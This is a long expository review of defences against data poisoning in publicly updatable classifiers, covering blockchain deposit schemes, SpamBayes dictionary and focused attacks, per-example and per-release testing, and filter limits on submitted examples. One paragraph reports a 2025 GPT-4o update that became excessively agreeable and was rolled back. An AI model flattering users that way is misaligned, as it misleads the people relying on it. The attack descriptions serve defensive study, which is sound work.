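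The larger difficulty is that refunds depend on the predictions of the classifier under attack. Once it is corrupt enough, its predictions match false labels instead of true ones, so attackers recover their deposits and honest contributors lose theirs. Contributors can also avoid risk by submitting only examples that the classifier already gets right. Harris and Waggoner worry that this would bias the classifier towards what it has already learned, and suggest that the contract could reject duplicates or near-duplicates. A perceptron learns nothing from examples it already classifies correctly, yet each refund increases the contributor's share of other people's deposits. A refund is therefore only weak evidence that an example was correctly labelled and useful for training.

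### Payment for lowering the loss on a hidden test set

The other paid scheme needs an outside provider, such as a company or university, to supply a test set and a bounty of B units of money. The provider divides the test set into 100 equal parts and publishes a cryptographic hash of each. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible. The smart contract picks 10 of the hashes at random, and the provider must publish the matching parts. If the provider doesn't, the process stops and the bounty stays locked in the contract.

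Contributors can then inspect a tenth of the test set before risking any money. Without this step, a provider could secretly fill the test set with wrong labels, submit matching data under another name, and win the stakes of honest contributors. The check is most effective against large-scale tampering. If the provider tampers with 20 of the 100 parts, the chance that none of them is among the 10 revealed is just under 10%. With five tampered parts, the chance is 58%. Contributors also have to recognise the wrong labels in the parts they inspect.

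Each contributor then stakes one unit and submits data, and the classifier learns from it. When the period ends, the provider publishes the remaining 90 parts. The smart contract checks them against their hashes and calculates the loss L of each successive version of the classifier on these parts, on a scale from 0 to 1. If contributor t's data changed the classifier from version t − 1 to version t, the contributor's balance changes by

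L(version t − 1) − L(version t)

For a bounty of B units, where B is greater than one, the contract repeats the calculation B times. Anyone whose balance falls below one unit drops out, and the contract then compares the next contributor's version with that of the last person still taking part.

Suppose the bounty is 10 and the initial loss is 0.40. Ana's data lower the loss to 0.36, Boris's raise it to 0.41 and Clara's lower it to 0.35. In the first round Ana gains 0.04, Boris loses 0.05 and Clara gains 0.06. Boris then drops out with 0.95. In each of the other nine rounds Ana gains 0.04 and Clara gains 0.01, because the contract now compares Clara with Ana. Ana finishes with 1.40 and Clara with 1.15.

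The three together receive 0.50 more than they staked, which is the bounty multiplied by the total improvement of 0.05. The other 9.5 units stay locked in the contract permanently. Harris and Waggoner intend this, because a provider who could recover unspent money would gain from a test set that showed no improvement. They expect only providers who value the finished classifier more than the whole bounty to take part.

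Boris did more harm than Ana did good, yet he lost only a twentieth of his stake. Under the published rules, most contributors of bad data would lose far less than their full deposit, although a 2019 Microsoft blog post about the project describes them as losing it. Harris and Waggoner note that larger stakes could cover larger losses, but are unsure whether this would benefit participants. The rules can also penalize people who repair damage. If Clara had lowered the loss only to 0.38, she would have gained 0.03 in the first round, lost 0.02 in each of the next two, and dropped out with 0.99.

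This scheme doesn't protect the classifier while people are contributing. The contract calculates payments only at the end and never reverses an update, so Boris's data stay in the classifier. But calculating the payments requires a test score for every version, so once the test data are public, anyone can find the version with the lowest loss. That version would be an obvious one to restore, although Harris and Waggoner use the scores only to divide the money.

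### Simulations of the deposit scheme

Harris and Waggoner first tried the deposit scheme on a perceptron that classified film reviews. They trained it on 8% of a standard set of IMDB reviews and had an honest and a hostile contributor supply the rest. The hostile one submitted about a sixth as often but was willing to pay about twice as much in deposits. According to *Sharing Updatable Models (SUM) on Blockchain Simulation*, the guide to the simulation code, the 8% was 2,000 of 25,000 reviews, and accuracy on hidden test data stayed at around 79%. The honest contributor made a profit.

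Harris then compared naive Bayes, nearest centroid and perceptron classifiers on three tasks. The classifiers used 1,000 common word pairs to judge whether a news article was reliable, nine fitness-tracker features such as heart rate and speed to tell cycling from running, and 1,000 common words to judge whether a film review was positive. Each classifier started with 10% of the training data, and two simulated agents submitted the remaining examples once each.

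| | Honest agent | Hostile agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting balance | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Average maximum deposit | 50 | 100 |
| Standard deviation of that maximum | 10 | 3 |
| Average time between updates | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Chance that a label is wrong | 0.01% | 100% |
| Chance of submitting | test accuracy plus 15 points | 100% |

The honest agent always submitted when accuracy was 85% or higher, but only 75% of the time when accuracy was 60%. It also waited for the required deposit to fall, whereas the hostile agent had a higher maximum deposit and could submit sooner after another update. Agents could claim refunds or report bad data after one day, much sooner than the week Harris and Waggoner had suggested. After nine days, either agent could take whatever remained of a deposit.

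Harris compared each classifier's accuracy with a baseline, its test accuracy after training on all the simulation's data. On the news articles, the perceptron was the most accurate, and naive Bayes exceeded its baseline. The honest agent profited and the hostile agent lost money with every classifier. The gap between them was widest with the perceptron.

The classifiers differed much more on the fitness data. Baseline accuracy was 97.0% for naive Bayes and 95.1% for both nearest centroid and the perceptron. Naive Bayes and nearest centroid stayed close to their baselines, while the perceptron's accuracy dropped sharply several times and eventually recovered. Harris tentatively suggests that this happened because the perceptron does not update on correct data when its prediction already matches the label. The hostile agent still lost a great deal of money, so a payment scheme can punish an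 attacker without keeping the classifier accurate.

On the film reviews, all three classifiers maintained their accuracy. Naive Bayes, with a baseline of 83.2%, did best. The honest agent profited with each classifier, and the hostile agent lost most or all of its starting balance.

A rough calculation supports Harris's explanation of the perceptron's behaviour. If both agents kept to their average times, one label in seven (about 14%) was false, and clean and poisoned updates would be equally frequent at about 86% accuracy. On the fitness data, a good perceptron is well above that level, so false labels lower its accuracy until it disagrees with enough true labels to recover. The film-review perceptron of 2019, at about 79%, was already below 86%, where most updates are clean.

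Harris instead attributes the stability on film reviews to the large number of features. This is also plausible, because a false label on a review containing 20 of the 1,000 words changes only 20 weights, while a false label on a fitness record can change all nine. The tasks differed both in the number of features and in how accurate a classifier could become, so the simulations can't show which mattered more.

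The perceptron was also the cheapest classifier to run overall. On the fitness data, an update cost about a third of a dollar with any of the three classifiers, so naive Bayes would have avoided the instability at little extra cost. With 1,000 features, the perceptron saved money mainly because it was cheaper to install.

### How far the simulations support reverting

Harris concludes that users can fork a corrupted classifier from a point when it scored higher on a hidden test set, or retrain it on data identified as good. None of the simulations included a rollback, a fork or retraining. The perceptron recovered on the fitness data because the honest agent kept submitting true labels. A user who had switched to an earlier version during each drop would probably have had better predictions, but Harris didn't measure how much better, how quickly a user would have noticed each drop, or what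 would have happened if the hostile agent had attacked the fork.

The honest agent also checked the classifier's accuracy on test data before submitting, which real contributors may be unable to do, since the deposit scheme is meant for cases in which nobody provides a test set. The check protected the agent's money, because a corrupt classifier would have rejected its labels, but it also meant that the agent submitted less when the classifier most needed correction. At 60% accuracy, the hostile agent's share of the labels would have risen from about 14% to 18%.

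Microsoft's guide to the code predicts that people will notice when a classifier performs badly and stop contributing to it. That would limit the money honest people lose, but it would leave the classifier to the attacker. The perceptron's recoveries are therefore no evidence that a public classifier would recover after its honest contributors left.

The simulations also had only two agents, so they left out much of what happens in a crowd. Real contributors disagree about ambiguous reviews, make far more mistakes than one in 10,000, and may not bother to report bad data. Several attackers could work together, or build up verified examples with true labels before submitting false ones. The simulated attacker didn't choose its inputs or aim at particular errors, so the results concern an indiscriminate attack.

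The attacker's limited budget may also explain part of the apparent robustness. Both agents started with 10,000 units, and an attacker who has spent everything can't submit more false labels. Harris proposes testing how much an honest agent would have to spend to stop a much richer attacker. Deposits alone may not deter a spammer or a competitor, who may earn more from a damaged classifier than they lose on the blockchain.

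### Later work on the framework

Microsoft renamed the project Sharing Updatable Models, and the code remains public. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded a change to it as late as March 2025, but Microsoft's project page lists only the papers from 2019 and 2020. Microsoft calls the software a proof of concept that is not ready for production in its instructions for the demo.

Ben Chaabene, Amayed and Cheriet (2022), in *Leveraging Centric Data Federated Learning Using Blockchain For Integrity Assurance*, tried to avoid the cost of storage by combining a similar deposit scheme with the InterPlanetary File System, a network of computers that find files by their hashes. The blockchain has to hold only the hash of a large data set. When someone trains a new version of the model on their own computer, they put it in a new smart contract that refers to the previous one, which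 preserves a chain of checkpoints.

Ben Chaabene and colleagues tested their system with an honest and a malicious contributor. A film-review classifier's accuracy rose from 78% to 82.9% as the honest contributor corrected the malicious one's data and collected rewards for doing so. The researchers report no results without the deposits or without the attack for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much the payments helped. They also did not test a rollback.

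Moving files off the blockchain weakens the main advantage of the original design. According to Microsoft's guide, many such storage systems can't ensure a model stays available if a computer goes offline. If nobody kept a checkpoint's file, it can't be recovered from its hash, which can only prove that a restored checkpoint is the right one.

In *AuditFL*, Balla and Lalis (2026) accept this trade-off for federated learning, in which contributors train a model on their own data and send in only the resulting changes. A coordinator combines the changes and publishes a checkpoint after each round. The system stores its files outside a blockchain, which records their identifiers along with deposits, refunds and rewards. In a test with 200 contributors and 12 rounds, the system stored 2,413 files this way, which matches 2,400 contributions plus 13 versions of the model. Balla and Lalis assume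 that the file storage is reliable, and they caution that malicious updates may still affect the model.

Even a good record of who contributed what doesn't show whether a contribution was harmful. *iGRAIL* (2026), a system for medical data, checks that each update comes from an authorised contributor and that nobody has altered or re-sent it. These checks stopped tampered and unauthorised updates, but they can't detect malicious parameters from a contributor with valid credentials. A hostile volunteer on a public classifier poses much the same problem, because the blockchain records false labels just as it records correct ones.

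Several systems that build on Harris and Waggoner's work no longer accept every update. *Blockchain and Machine Learning for Fraud Detection* (Pranto, Hasib and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which companies train a shared fraud detector on their private transactions. A smart contract directs users to the best version so far, and a new version must meet a standard based on several performance measures to replace it. *Enhancing Web Spam Detection through a Blockchain-Enabled Crowdsourcing Mechanism* (Kader, Kang and Seneviratne, 2024) describes a system that retrains a spam detector with each contribution and measures the change in accuracy on a base data set. If accuracy rises, the data join the training set and the contributor earns a reward, but if it falls, the contributor loses their stake.

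*On-Chain Decentralized Learning and Cost-Effective Inference for DeFi Attack Mitigation* (Alhaidari, Palanisamy and Krishnamurthy, 2025) combines a test of this kind with rollback. Its classifier detects attacks on financial services that run on smart contracts. It accepts an update only if it improves at least one of four measures on a public test set without worsening the others. An attacker might still design an update that passes the test and lets certain attacks through, so participants with money at stake can vote to restore the last stable version. The vote changes the classifier for everybody, whereas in Harris and Waggoner's design each user decides alone when to go back. Voting therefore protects users who never test the classifier, but it takes time to organise, and a hostile majority could use it to restore a version that suits them.

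## The case for testing each update on held-out data before accepting it

Restoring an earlier checkpoint repairs a classifier only after people have received its bad predictions. An operator can prevent those predictions by testing each update on held-out data and rejecting harmful ones before they reach the live classifier. This idea predates Harris and Waggoner's public classifier by more than a decade. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed how to disable SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads, and then tried a test that rejects harmful training messages.

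### How a dictionary can disable a spam filter

SpamBayes gives each word a score from 0, typical of legitimate mail, to 1, typical of spam. Suppose the training data contain S spam messages and L legitimate ones, and that a word appears in s of the spam messages and l of the legitimate ones. Its raw score is

P = L·s / (L·s + S·l)

This is the share of spam that contains the word, divided by the sum of that share and the same share for legitimate mail. A word seen once, in a spam message, would have a raw score of 1, which is far too confident. The filter therefore averages the raw score with a neutral value of 0.5. The SpamBayes developer Peters (2003), in *Give up on experimental_ham_spam_imbalance_adjustment?*, gives the neutral value's weight as 0.45. The raw score's weight is normally the number of training messages that contain the word, n = s + l, so the final score is

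f = (0.45 × 0.5 + n·P) / (0.45 + n)

SpamBayes classifies a message by combining the scores of up to 150 words in it, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. The combined score, like the word scores, runs from 0 to 1. SpamBayes labels the message spam if the combined score is above 0.9, legitimate if it is 0.15 or below, and "unsure" otherwise.

A dictionary attack, which fills spam with ordinary words, takes effect when the filter next retrains. Nelson and colleagues assume it retrains about once a week.

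An inbox might hold 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, with "quarterly" appearing in two of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones. The word's raw score is 2/52 and its final score is 0.04, a strong sign of legitimate mail. The attacker then adds 101 spam messages containing the word, about 1% of the training set. Now 103 of 5,101 spam messages contain "quarterly", and its score is 0.67, a mild sign of spam. As in naive Bayes, the score of a common word changes much less. If "please" appears in 200 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, the same attack raises its score only from 0.17 to 0.23. Most of the damage comes from the many words that are rare in the training data.

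Words that the attacker leaves out keep their low scores, so the choice of vocabulary matters. An English dictionary of 98,568 words did less harm than the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a network of discussion groups, because the Usenet list included slang and common misspellings. When attack messages built from the Usenet list made up 1% of the training messages, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the 1% is a little misleading because the attack messages were very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the other mail combined.

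An attacker who expects one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, needs far less text. Nelson and colleagues call this a focused attack. The attacker fills the spam with words that the bid probably contains, such as the competitor's name and products. Wrong guesses do little to weaken the attack, because each word is scored independently and raising a word's score never makes a message look more legitimate. In their experiment, 300 attack messages aimed at an inbox of 5,000 changed the classification of 60% of the targets, even though the attacker guessed only 30% of each target's words.

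Making the scores slower to change would weaken both attacks, but users depend on the filter responding quickly to corrections. Peters describes a filter trained on 30,000 legitimate messages and 100 spam messages, in which "fudge" has appeared in 100 legitimate messages and no spam. A single spam message containing the word raises its score from 0.002 to 0.749. SpamBayes had an experimental option that reduced such jumps when one class greatly outnumbered the other. With it, the score in this example rises from 0.287 to 0.687. Peters wanted to turn the option off because users with very unbalanced mail kept correcting the filter and saw hardly any effect. Testing each update before accepting it is a way to keep the quick response to corrections while rejecting harmful updates.

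### Reject On Negative Impact

The test that Nelson and colleagues proposed, Reject On Negative Impact, measures what a candidate message would do to a small filter:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from the mail already collected.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. Classify the 50 validation messages with both filters and count the errors.
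4. Do this five times with new samples and average the difference.
5. Leave the candidate out of the real training set if it adds too many errors.

The tiny training sets magnify the effect of one message. In the full inbox, a single dictionary message would raise the score of "quarterly" only from 0.04 to 0.06. But most words in the validation mail are new to a filter trained on 20 messages, so it gives them the neutral score of 0.5 and ignores them. One dictionary message labelled spam raises every such word it contains to (0.225 + 1)/1.45, or 0.84, which makes legitimate messages look like spam. An ordinary spam message has the same effect only on the few such words it contains.

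Nelson and colleagues tested 120 ordinary spam messages and seven kinds of dictionary attack, 15 times each. Every dictionary message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between these figures would have caught every attack message with no false alarms. Half of the mail was spam, so the 50 validation messages included only about 25 legitimate ones, and even a harmless spam message could make the small filter misclassify more than a sixth of them. Nelson and colleagues called the experiment preliminary, and in a larger one they again caught every dictionary message but also rejected about 3% of ordinary mail.

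The test failed against focused attacks because it measures harm to mail the operator already has, while a focused attack targets a message that has yet to arrive. If none of the 50 validation messages resembles the competitor's bid, the attack adds few errors on them. In the larger experiment, the test removed only a quarter of the attack messages even when the attacker knew every word of the target. An operator could put examples of especially important mail into every validation sample, but this would help only against attacks the operator had foreseen.

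Correctly labeled examples can also fail the test. When spammers adopt a new style that resembles legitimate mail, the first correct reports of it may cause errors on the old validation messages, and the filter then rejects the examples it needs to learn the new style.

Nelson and colleagues also tried leaving the attack messages in the training set and adjusting the two cut-offs for "unsure". They trained a filter on half of the data and used the other half to find cut-offs that best separated its scores. The filter then never classified legitimate mail as spam, but even when only 1% of the inbox was poisoned, it labelled almost all spam as unsure, so users would have had to sort most of it themselves.

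### Testing a whole model before release

An operator can train a new version on all the messages and test the result, instead of judging messages one by one. Bursztein (2018) recommends this in *Attacks against machine learning*, based on experience with abuse at Google, where spammers had tried to mislead Gmail's filter with false reports. Bursztein also advises operators to limit the share of training data that any small group of users can supply. They can cap the number of examples per user or give less weight to each further report from the same user. If one account sends 5,000 of a week's 20,000 reports, a cap of 50 reduces its share from 25% to about 0.3%. An attacker can get around the cap by using many accounts, which Bursztein notes are for sale on black markets.

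The operator then compares the new version with the old one. In a dark launch, both classify the same live traffic, but users see only the old version's answers. An A/B test gives the new version to a fraction of users, and a backtest runs it on past traffic. Counting the messages that the two versions classify differently requires no labels, so an operator can do it on millions of messages. But an attack and a useful response to new spam can both raise the count, so someone has to look at a sample of those messages.

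Bursztein's other safeguard is a golden dataset, a curated collection of attacks and normal content that a new version must classify accurately before launch. Because its labels are trustworthy, the operator can use it to tell whether a change makes the classifier worse, and it provides a fixed standard for every version. If an operator instead compares each weekly version only with the one before and tolerates a loss of 0.2 percentage points, an attacker could lower accuracy by about 10 points in a year without any version failing the test. A minimum score on the golden dataset would stop this much sooner, provided the poisoned labels cause errors on the examples in it. The dataset needs new examples as spam changes, and someone must check those too, or the attacker's labels will end up in the test.

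An online learner normally updates continuously, but its operator can release the updates in daily batches instead. The live classifier stays fixed while a copy learns from the day's examples. If the copy passes a test on held-out data, it replaces the live classifier overnight. If it fails, the operator discards it, and users never see its predictions. The drawback is that each day's corrections don't reach users until the next day.

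### The cost of testing every example

Reject On Negative Impact trains ten small filters and makes 500 classifications for each candidate message. For 10,000 new messages a week, that is 100,000 filters and five million classifications, or about half as many if the operator reuses the same five samples for every candidate. In the larger experiment by Nelson's group, an unoptimised version of this test made training take roughly a hundred times as long. Testing one weekly release on a golden dataset of 5,000 messages takes 5,000 classifications.

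Testing a perceptron takes much less computation. An update changes only the weights of the words in one message, so the operator needs to recalculate scores only for held-out messages that contain any of those words. The operator doesn't need to test examples that cause no update. In the earlier example, with 95% accuracy and a tenth of the labels flipped, that leaves 14 in 100 to check.

Testing each version only before release takes less computation than testing every update, but it wastes data. If 100 bad labels among 10,000 make a version fail, the operator has to discard the 9,900 good ones too or search for the bad ones. An attacker who makes every version fail also stops the classifier from learning, which may be enough for a spammer to get a new kind of message through.

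Testing single examples has a different weakness, which is that it can miss false labels that do harm only in combination. The two-word filter, for example, stopped treating "prize" as a sign of spam only after a second false label. The first would cause no new errors on held-out messages that contain just one of the two words, so it would pass the test. An operator who tests every example therefore still has reason to test the accumulated effect of the updates from time to time.

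### Cheaper tests and smaller trusted sets

Newer methods estimate an example's effect instead of retraining a model to measure it. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) does this for models that summarise text, using influence functions, which estimate how the loss on clean validation data would change if one training example counted for slightly more. It averages these estimates over 1,000 clean documents. The highest-scoring fifth of the training data contained 87–89% of the poisoned examples. Taking only the top tenth reduced this to 71–73%, while taking the top half tripled the number of false positives. If 500 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, the top fifth would contain about 440 of them and 1,560 clean ones. Influence scores are therefore better for making a shortlist than for deciding what to reject, and the method passes its shortlist to a second filter that examines meaning.

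*KAIROS* (2025), a method for scoring the value of training data, needs fewer trusted examples. Most of its experiments used 300 clean validation examples to score 10,000 noisy ones, so that a reviewer could inspect the most suspicious first. But *SAGE* (2026) argues that it is often impractical to gather the hundreds or thousands of verified clean examples that existing defences need. *SAGE* also uses the poisoned examples that inspectors find, and judges each remaining example by how closely it resembles the verified clean and poisoned ones. A defence that has only clean examples for comparison has to treat anything unusual as suspect, including honest examples of something new.

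Some systems can take their test data from the user. Gregoriadis, de Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems*, study search engines whose users train ranking models on their own clicks and send the models to one another. Their method, RankGuard, tests an incoming model on the recipient's past searches. For each search it calculates how much better the incoming model explains the clicks than the current one does, after correcting for people's tendency to click on whatever is at the top. If the average improvement over n searches is m, with standard deviation s, then

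t = √n · m / s

and the incoming model receives the weight

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−4t))

The new model is a weighted average of the incoming model, with weight α, and the current model, with weight 1 − α. Suppose an incoming model is slightly worse, with m = −0.05 and s = 0.5. With 100 past searches, t is −1 and the incoming model gets a weight of just under 2%. With four past searches, t is −0.2 and the weight is 31%, so a new user's model would include much of a bad model.

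Gregoriadis and colleagues simulated 100 users, 20 of whom trained their models on clicks that favoured irrelevant results. On one standard data set, ranking quality for the honest users, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.404 with RankGuard and 0.089 when they averaged in every model they received. Users who never exchanged models reached 0.326, so the test preserved most of the benefit of collaboration. Checking one linear model against 1,000 past searches took 0.13 seconds on one processor core, so computing time, which was a drawback of Reject On Negative Impact, is much less of an obstacle here.

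RankGuard did worse against attackers who knew a user's current model and entire click history. These attackers could design harmful models that passed the test, and ranking quality dropped below what users achieved on their own. Gregoriadis and colleagues largely solved this by testing each incoming model on a new random fifth of the history, so attackers could no longer predict the result exactly. This worked only after users had made roughly 80 to 150 searches. Operators of golden datasets have a similar reason to keep them secret or vary the examples they use.

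Poisoned updates can also be detected without held-out data. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) examine how a model's parameters change from one batch to the next. Their method uses the last two updates to calculate a score that excludes the influence of earlier batches. If the score is far above its recent average, one of the two batches is probably poisoned. The score doesn't show which, so the method discards both updates and restores the model to its state before them. In tests on two image datasets, with 10 of 100 batches poisoned, it detected every attack. On one dataset, accuracy had stayed "deceptively stable", so a check on accuracy alone might have missed the poisoned batches.

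Hu and Duan prove that in linear regression with their defence, the final error shrinks towards zero as clean batches accumulate, provided the number of poisoned batches stays fixed. The part of the error bound due to the attack grows with the square of that number, so doubling the number of poisoned batches quadruples that part. If the attacker poisons a constant share of all batches and makes the change look like drift, no method in the family Hu and Duan study can guarantee that the model converges. Rejecting batches doesn't help when nearly all of them are poisoned, because the model then has almost nothing left to learn from.

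### Official guidance and an update that passed its tests

Official guidance favours checks before training. In its taxonomy, NIST notes that attacks on general accuracy usually show up in standard performance measures, but that preventing them during training may be better than discovering them during testing or use. It lists Reject On Negative Impact, which it calls "Region of Non-Interest", among the methods for cleaning training data, and says that later methods need less computation.

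*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and American, Australian, New Zealand and British partners, calls for verification and validation every time new data or user feedback enters a model. For an online learner, this would literally mean a test after each example, so operators with many contributors would probably have to batch examples. The guidance also recommends a signed, unalterable record of data changes to help trace bad data to its source. It advises against storing suspicious data, but an operator who deletes every rejected example can't reinstate any that turn out to be legitimate.

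A thorough release test can pass a bad update even when no attacker is involved. In spring 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, by training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new version was excessively agreeable. OpenAI later said that its offline evaluations had generally looked good and that the small number of users in its A/B tests had seemed to like the model. According to The Decoder, some experts had raised concerns about the chatbot's style, but OpenAI had no test for excessive friendliness. The company rolled the update back and published an account of the failure, which Willison (2025) compared to a good report on a service outage. It also decided that behaviour problems would block future launches even if other test results were positive.

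## The case for rejecting examples that fall outside set limits

Most of the tests described so far measure how an update changes the classifier. Another kind of filter checks only the submitted example and rejects it if it falls outside set limits, for instance because its features are unusually large or it is far from other examples with the same label. Checking an example with 1,000 features takes roughly a thousand multiplications, far less computation than Reject On Negative Impact requires. An attacker can still submit poisoned examples within the limits, but if those examples move the classifier slowly enough, clean examples can undo the damage.

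### Attacks on the final model and on the whole stream

What counts as slow enough depends on whether the attacker wants to damage the final classifier or cause errors throughout the stream. Wang and Chaudhuri tested both kinds of attack on classifiers that learned by online gradient descent from streams of 400 examples, with a loose limit that kept every feature between −1 and 1. Attackers who calculated how each example would affect all the later weights were highly effective on three of the four data sets, the exception being a simple artificial one with two features. Flipping labels without changing the inputs did less harm.

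When the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, attacks on the final classifier mostly changed examples near the end of the stream, which left no time for clean examples to correct the weights. Attacks on the whole stream tended to change examples near the start. When the learning rate fell quickly, both kinds of attack concentrated on the start, and the classifier was especially vulnerable, probably because its weights depended heavily on a few early examples. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest predicting with the average of the weights from the second half of the stream, but they did not test this.

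### Four filters

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, examined how much protection stricter limits give. They again used online gradient descent on the logistic loss, and assumed that the attacker knows the filter and submits only examples that pass it. They compared four rules:

- A length cap accepts an example only if its feature vector x is no longer than R. The other three rules include this cap as well.
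- A trusted labeller lets anyone submit an input, but a reliable person or program supplies the label.
- A centroid limit accepts an example only if it lies within a distance τ of the centroid of its labelled class.
- The slab rule limits distance only along the line that joins the two centroids. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the centroids and μ_y is that of the labelled class, it requires |(μ₊ − μ₋)·(x − μ_y)| ≤ τ.

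Suppose that messages have two features, and that spam averages (2, 0) and legitimate mail averages (−2, 0), so the line joining the centroids is horizontal. If the slab rule allows a distance of 1 from each centroid along this line, it accepts an example labelled spam when the first feature is between 1 and 3, and one labelled legitimate when it is between −3 and −1, whatever the second feature is. (The formula multiplies this distance by the distance between the centroids, so τ is 4.) On a graph, the two accepted regions are vertical strips. The slab rule accepts an example at (2, 4) labelled spam, although a centroid limit of 1 would reject it. Both rules reject a typical legitimate message, at (−2, 0), if somebody labels it spam.

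### Which models an attacker can reach

A length cap on its own never stops an attacker who wants a particular set of weights. The attacker can submit examples that point from the current weights towards the target, and Wang and colleagues prove that each one reduces the remaining distance by at least a fixed fraction. If λ is the length of the target weight vector and ε is how close the attacker needs to get, the attack succeeds once the number of poisoned examples exceeds

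C · log(λ/ε)

where C depends on the cap and the learning rate. For instance, if each example removes 10% of the distance, 44 examples leave less than 1% of it and 88 leave less than 0.01%. Halving a small cap roughly doubles C, so a stricter cap slows the attack but also rejects more clean examples. A long history of clean examples doesn't help much either. It matters only through where it leaves the weights, so an attacker who can add examples at the end may need only a few.

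If the centroid or slab limits are tight enough, an attacker cannot reach some target weights, however many examples they submit. In the two-feature example, every accepted spam example has a first feature of at least 1, so learning from it raises the first weight. Every accepted legitimate example has a first feature of at most −1, and the update subtracts it, which also raises the first weight. A classifier that starts from zero weights therefore never gets a negative first weight, so an attacker cannot change its weights from (2, 0) to (−2, 0), which would reverse every prediction.

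This protection depends on keeping the origin, where both features are zero, outside the strips. If the slab rule allowed a distance of 2.5, an attacker could submit (−0.5, 0) labelled spam and lower the first weight. The number of examples the attacker needs would again grow only with the logarithm of the precision. The centroid limit fails in the same way once it exceeds the distance from the origin to the nearer centroid.

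The slab rule can usually exclude the origin while rejecting fewer clean examples. Suppose there are 100 features, each varying independently around its class average with a standard deviation of 1, and each centroid is still 2 away from the origin. The deviations in 100 features add up, so a typical clean example is about 10 away from its centroid. A centroid limit that keeps half of the clean examples must therefore be about 10, which is far too loose to exclude the origin. Along the line between the centroids, however, about 95% of clean examples lie within 2 of their centroid.

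These theorems concern exact targets, but an attacker can do harm without reaching any particular one. For example, the weights might be (2, 0), with a learning rate of 1 and a length cap that permits an example at (1, 5). If that example is labelled spam, it passes the slab rule and changes the weights to about (2.12, 0.60). The first weight rises, as it must, but the second rises too, which tilts the boundary.

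Using a trusted labeller leaves a similar gap. Suppose the labeller always applies the correct rule, that a message is spam if its first feature is positive. An attacker then can't reverse the classifier, but can submit inputs such as (0.1, 0.9), which are correctly labelled spam and mostly raise the second weight. The theorem implies that such inputs can quickly move the weights from (1, 0) to (2, 9). With those weights, the classifier gives a spam message at (1, −0.5) a score of −2.5 and lets it through.

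Some filters fall between these extremes because they exclude the origin but still accept examples in the direction the attacker wants. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who wants to raise a classifier's single weight from 0.5 to 1. If the attacker can choose any input, one example with a value of about 1.63 is enough. If the filter accepts only the value 10, the attacker needs at least eight examples, and if it accepts only 20, at least 551. Larger inputs require more examples because the classifier already predicts them with such high confidence that each one barely changes the weight.

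### When clean examples outpace poisoned ones

During an attack on the whole stream, clean examples keep arriving and counteract the poisoned ones. Wang and colleagues compare two tasks in which the attacker may add one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, at any position. In both tasks, the filter rejects examples longer than 1, the weights start at zero and the learning rate is 1.

In the first task, each clean example has a single feature, which is 1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, so the classifier is right whenever its only weight is positive. If the weight is zero or higher, one poisoned example can lower it to −0.5 at worst, and one clean example then raises it to about 0.12. Each further poisoned example in a row lowers the weight by less than 0.5, while each clean example raises a negative weight by more than 0.5. The attacker therefore can't cause more errors than there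 are poisoned examples, which limits errors to 10% of the clean examples.

The second task has 10,000 features. Each clean example has one nonzero feature, again 1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, so it changes only one weight. A given feature appears in one clean example out of 10,000 on average. A poisoned example can contain 1,000 nonzero features, each with a value of about 0.03, and lower 1,000 weights at once. This reduces the sum of all the weights by at least 15.8, while ten clean examples raise it by at most 5.2. Because the attacker lowers only weights that aren't already negative, the sum can't keep falling, so there must usually be few nonnegative weights left to attack. With a probability above 99%, the classifier misclassifies at least half of the first million clean examples.

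The share of poisoned examples is the same in both tasks, but a clean example gives the classifier all the information it needs in the first task and almost none in the second. A lower length cap would make matters worse, because every clean example has a length of exactly 1 and the filter would reject them all. A slab rule would work much better against this attack. All the clean examples of one class have the same position along the line between the centroids, so a very tight limit would keep them while rejecting the attacker's examples. An attacker who knew about the rule would have to find different examples.

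### Results on four data sets

Wang and colleagues then tested three of the filters on real data, leaving out the trusted labeller because they had no suitable labelling program. The tasks were to recognise breast cancer from medical measurements, judge IMDB film reviews, tell the digits 1 and 7 apart in MNIST, and tell bags from sandals in FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images.

| Data set | Features | Clean examples for setting the limits | Clean training examples | Poisoned examples added at the end |
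|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 9 | 100 | 400 | 80 |
| IMDB | 100 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 200 |
| MNIST | 784 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 100 |
| FashionMNIST | 784 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 100 |

In the tests of the final classifier, the attacker tried to reverse the weights learned from clean data. Under loose limits, three of the four attacks usually came close to doing this, even on the image data, where just over 1% of the examples were poisoned. The fourth attack, designed for batch learning, failed because it ignored the order of the examples. The slab rule could still prevent a reversal when it kept 70% to 80% of the clean examples, a wider safe range than either of the other filters had.

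To measure errors along the whole stream, Wang and colleagues used 400 examples for breast cancer and 1,000 for the other tasks, and poisoned 10% of them at random positions. The slab rule was the most effective filter on all four data sets. The length cap was the least effective overall, and the centroid limit did better than it on every data set except IMDB. Error rates were usually lowest when the limits kept 70% or 90% of the examples. Stricter limits removed too much useful data, and looser ones let the attacker move the weights too quickly. The slab rule also kept errors low when the attacker controlled 20% of the stream.

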